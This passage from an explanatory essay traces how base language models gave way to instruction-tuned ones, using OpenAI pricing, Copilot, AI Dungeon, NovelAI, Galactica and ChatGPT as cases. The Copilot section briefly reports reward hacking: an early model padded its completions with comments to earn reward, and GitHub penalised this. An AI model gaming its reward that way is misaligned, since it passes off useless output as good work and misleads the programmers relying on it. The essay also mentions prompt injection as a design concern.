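| From March 2023 | $20 | $2 (gpt-3.5-turbo) |

OpenAI rated gpt-3.5-turbo "on par with Instruct Davinci" on its pricing page, so customers could get the quality of the older tuned models for a tenth of the price. The company also recommended the new model for many non-chat tasks. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* reported that early testers had switched from text-davinci-003 with only small changes to their prompts.

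The announcement attributed the low price to "system-wide optimizations" that had cut ChatGPT's costs by 90% in about three months. Much of that saving probably had little to do with instruction tuning, since OpenAI also charged $2 for the smaller base model that replaced davinci in August 2023. Tuning may still have contributed, because it lets a smaller, cheaper model give answers people like. Labelers had preferred the smallest InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

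Customers who wanted to fine-tune a base model also faced unfavourable prices. The September 2022 price cut did not apply to fine-tuned models, which one customer called "the real wallet eaters" under the forum announcement, *The OpenAI API is now more affordable* (Angela, 2022). By 2024, running a fine-tuned davinci-002 cost $12 per million tokens, six times the price of the untuned version. A fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo cost $3 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's price list. A 1,000-token prompt with a 250-token answer therefore cost 1.5 cents on the fine-tuned base model and 0.45 cents on the fine-tuned assistant. OpenAI is now closing self-service fine-tuning for its chat models as well, and the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

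A less obvious difference is that OpenAI first sold GPT-3 under stricter rules than gpt-3.5-turbo. In 2021 it reviewed new applications and required precautions such as limits on use, identity checks or a person to check the output. By March 2023 it had dropped the review because its automatic monitoring had improved, and it released gpt-3.5-turbo just afterwards.

### Code completion

An unfinished computer program is a good prompt for a base model because the programmer wants the rest of it. In 2021, GitHub, a Microsoft company, introduced Copilot, a programming assistant that used a version of Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token. Copilot sends the model the code around the cursor and suggests a continuation, which the programmer can accept with one key or ignore by typing on.

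This removes most of the difficulties of using a base model. Nobody has to invent a suitable document, and because the output is usually short and someone who understands the subject checks it immediately, a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds.

By 2023 Copilot had about 1.5 million users, according to The Decoder's *Big AI needs to overcome the high scaling costs of generative AI*. The article cites an anonymous source who told the *Wall Street Journal* that early that year Microsoft was losing more than $20 per user per month while charging $10. Programmers clearly wanted code completion, but the subsidised price makes it hard to know what they would have paid.

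Copilot is the best commercial evidence for the strong reading, and chat models have not made its original feature, code completion, obsolete. Completion was still the most widely used part of Copilot when GitHub described its latest model in *The road to better completions*. GitHub found that newer chat models were worse at filling a gap in existing code. They put text in the wrong place, repeated the code before the cursor or overwrote the code after it.

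GitHub's remedy was a different kind of tuning. It first trained a model on code from nearly 10 million repositories (collections of programming files), then on artificial examples of correctly filled gaps. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to reward suggestions that were correct, relevant and helpful. An early version learned to earn reward by padding its completions with comments, and GitHub had to penalise this. Programmers accepted and kept 20% more text from the finished model than from GitHub's previous custom model. GitHub had developed both models for completion, so this figure doesn't measure the gain over an untuned one.

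For a newer feature that suggests where to edit next, GitHub did compare its work with what it called "vanilla" models. The first model to beat them was trained by supervised fine-tuning on recordings of people editing code, and GitHub later added reinforcement learning. Tuning can therefore benefit programmers who don't want a chatbot. In 2026 Copilot still offers completion, but no longer relies on a model trained only to predict.

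### AI Dungeon and NovelAI

Fiction was the other natural market for a model that continues text. In AI Dungeon, a text adventure from the company Latitude, the player types an action and the model writes what happens next. Its creator, Nick Walton, told Publishers Weekly that more than a million people a month were playing it by August 2020 (*AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons*, 2020). GPT-3 doesn't fully explain the game's popularity, because the game began in 2019 with GPT-2, the previous model, and AI21 Labs reports that it already had about a million users after a month.

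Latitude later turned to AI21, which built models for the game. According to Plushcap's summary of an AI21 case study, the two problems with the earlier arrangement were OpenAI's restrictions on creative content and the high cost of running the models. AI21 was promoting its own service, so its account of a competitor needs some caution. Still, neither complaint was about GPT-3's ability to follow instructions, and AI21's own Jurassic-1 had no instruction tuning either. Part of the retreat from OpenAI's base models was therefore a response to OpenAI's terms.

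By mid-2026 none of the models in AI Dungeon's *AI Models and their Differences* was an untuned base model. The technical details show that Gemma 31B, which the list calls a "base Google model", is the instruction-tuned version. AI Dungeon made Muse and Wayfarer 2 by tuning a base model from the French company Mistral for storytelling. To produce training examples for Wayfarer 2, two language models played through adventures together, one as the narrator and the other as the player. The training data also included a small amount of ordinary instruction data, according to Featherless AI's *Wayfarer 2 12B*.

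To get a model called Madness to finish an interrupted sentence, AI Dungeon advises players to add the instruction "Now write what would happen if the text didn't stop." A base model would finish the sentence without being asked. But players can now control the point of view, the pace and the behaviour of characters with ordinary instructions, and much of AI Dungeon's advice explains how.

NovelAI, a storytelling service that opened in June 2021, kept using base models for longer. It built its first models by training open base models further on fiction. In 2023 it pretrained its own base model, Kayra, which had 13 billion parameters, on about 1.6 trillion tokens of text. Its 2024 model, Erato, began as the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3. According to NovelAI's *Models*, the company then trained Erato on hundreds of billions more tokens, using more computing power than it had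 used to create Kayra.

In September 2025 NovelAI changed course and began offering GLM, an instruction-tuned model from the Chinese company Zhipu, warning that it might "behave in undesirable ways". In March 2026 it released Xialong, a version of GLM that it had trained on stories. NovelAI advertises that Xialong gives "genuinely different outcomes on retries", unlike models trained with reinforcement learning. Its customers evidently care about the variety that tuning tends to remove. But NovelAI tried to restore that variety to a tuned model instead of starting from a base model, and it used some reinforcement learning itself to stop Xialong repeating itself. GLM had 355 billion parameters, five times as many as Erato, so NovelAI may have chosen it more for its size than for its tuning.

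NovelAI still listed Kayra and Erato among its current models in 2026. Of the models in these products, they are the closest to base models, though NovelAI has specialised both in fiction and Kayra can also follow instructions. NovelAI's history shows that a small company could sell text predictors to writers for several years, but not that the market was large enough to fund a new one as capable as the best tuned models.

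### Galactica and ChatGPT

In November 2022 Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a base model trained on text that included 48 million scientific papers. Meta advertised it as able to summarise research, solve mathematics problems and write encyclopaedia articles. People soon posted examples of plausible but false science and some offensive output. Meta paused the demo after three days, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). Researchers could still request the models.

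In an account reproduced by Willison (2023), Ross Taylor, one of Galactica's developers, admitted a year later that the eight-person team had been overstretched and had released "a base model without checks". The team had assumed that people would take the model "warts and all", with four disclaimers about invented facts. One purpose of the demo was to collect scientists' questions, which would help with instruction tuning and RLHF later. Even Galactica's developers therefore saw the base model partly as a step towards a tuned one.

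ChatGPT appeared two weeks later and also invented facts, but it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months and 100 million weekly users within a year, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). The two launches differed in too many ways to show that tuning explains why ChatGPT succeeded and the untuned Galactica did not. Meta had promised help with science, where a false statement does more damage than in a casual chat. Joelle Pineau, then vice-president of AI research at Meta, said that Galactica was a research project and that people had wrongly expected a product. She also claimed that it invented facts less often than other models. Meta withdrew the demo because of the criticism rather than a lack of demand, and Pineau claimed that people were still asking for it.

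ChatGPT's growth is also hard to attribute to tuning alone. Two days before the launch, OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, another tuned model of the same generation, but it attracted far less attention. It cost money and came through an interface for developers, whereas ChatGPT was free and anyone could use it in a browser. Ease of use was clearly decisive. Tuning provided part of it by letting people type requests in their own words, and the free website provided the rest. No company offered the public a free chat site based on an equally good untuned model with a hidden prompt, so ChatGPT's growth can't be compared with that of an untuned equivalent.

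ChatGPT changed what businesses wanted to build. When OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo in March 2023, most of the companies it featured were making assistants, including a companion for Snapchat users and a shopping helper for Shopify. The study app Quizlet had used GPT-3 for three years to produce vocabulary exercises and practice tests, and was now adding a tutor that talked to students. A base model could compete fairly well with an instruction-tuned model at writing exercises, but was unlikely to do so as a tutor.

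### The reasons OpenAI gave

When OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would retire the original GPT-3 models, it wrote that a structured interface often produced better results than free text, and that chat models could handle "the vast majority of previous use cases" as well as conversation. It also said it wanted to make better use of its computing capacity. The experiments with labelers support the claim about better results, at least for requests like those of most customers. OpenAI acknowledged that token probabilities were still missing and that the chat models' "chattiness" was still a problem.

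The argument about capacity is convincing because OpenAI's behaviour fits it. On 1 March 2023 the company admitted that its service had been failing too often for two months, and three weeks later it announced the end of Codex, which used computing power and earned nothing. Replacing davinci with a smaller base model would also have freed capacity. Each model needs its own share of machines, so keeping a rarely used one can be expensive.

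OpenAI's other reason was the risk of prompt injection. The Completions interface combines the developer's instructions and the user's text in a single string, while the chat interface separates them into labelled messages. OpenAI explained in March that its software still turns these messages into one sequence of tokens before the model reads them, so the labels help only if the model has been trained to treat the messages differently. A base model has had no such training, so it was poorly suited to the chat interface in which OpenAI had decided to invest.

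In 2025 OpenAI cited "declining usage" when it scheduled its last two base models for shutdown. The same notice covered tuned models of similar age, including gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and some early versions of GPT-4. Usage of the base models may have declined only because they were old, since few customers would choose a weak model from 2023 at any price.

### Other possible motives

Outsiders have suggested that OpenAI also wanted to prevent misuse, avoid legal or public trouble and stop rivals from copying its work. OpenAI gave none of these as a reason for retiring the GPT-3 models, and the evidence for them varies.

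Preventing copying is the least likely reason companies withdrew base models, because rivals have mainly wanted to copy tuned ones. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on answers from text-davinci-003, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' output. Withdrawing the base model davinci would not have prevented either. OpenAI was also planning to add token probabilities to its chat interface, which would make copying easier.

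There is little direct evidence about liability, but a base model could embarrass a large company, as Galactica did Meta. When Meta released LLaMA three months after Galactica, researchers had to apply for access. Asked why, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people had thrown "vitriol" at the company over Galactica. The effect on Meta didn't last, since it published the weights of Llama 2, including the base versions, in July 2023. OpenAI was more exposed in one respect, because it ran its models on its own machines and had to answer for what customers did with them.

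Misuse was a concern from the beginning. At the launch in 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights, one of which was that it could respond to misuse. In 2021 it set its content filter to block too much rather than too little. Kahn also reported that OpenAI made InstructGPT the default because it was much less likely to go "off-the-rails". In *Completion models are now considered legacy*, a forum user suggested that older completion models were better for fiction but harder to keep "safe", though the user meant tuned models without a chat format.

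But misuse doesn't explain the timing very well. The first InstructGPT models obeyed harmful requests more readily than GPT-3 did, and OpenAI released two new base models in August 2023, long after its chat models had begun refusing such requests. Bucknall and Trager point out that keeping a model behind an interface helps a company sell it as well as prevent misuse.

The concern is a more plausible reason for not selling base GPT-4, which was far more capable than davinci and had no trained refusals. But a company short of computing power would also have hesitated to run a second version of its most expensive model for the few customers likely to want it. Either reason would have been enough, and OpenAI's notices about the older models don't show which one mattered.
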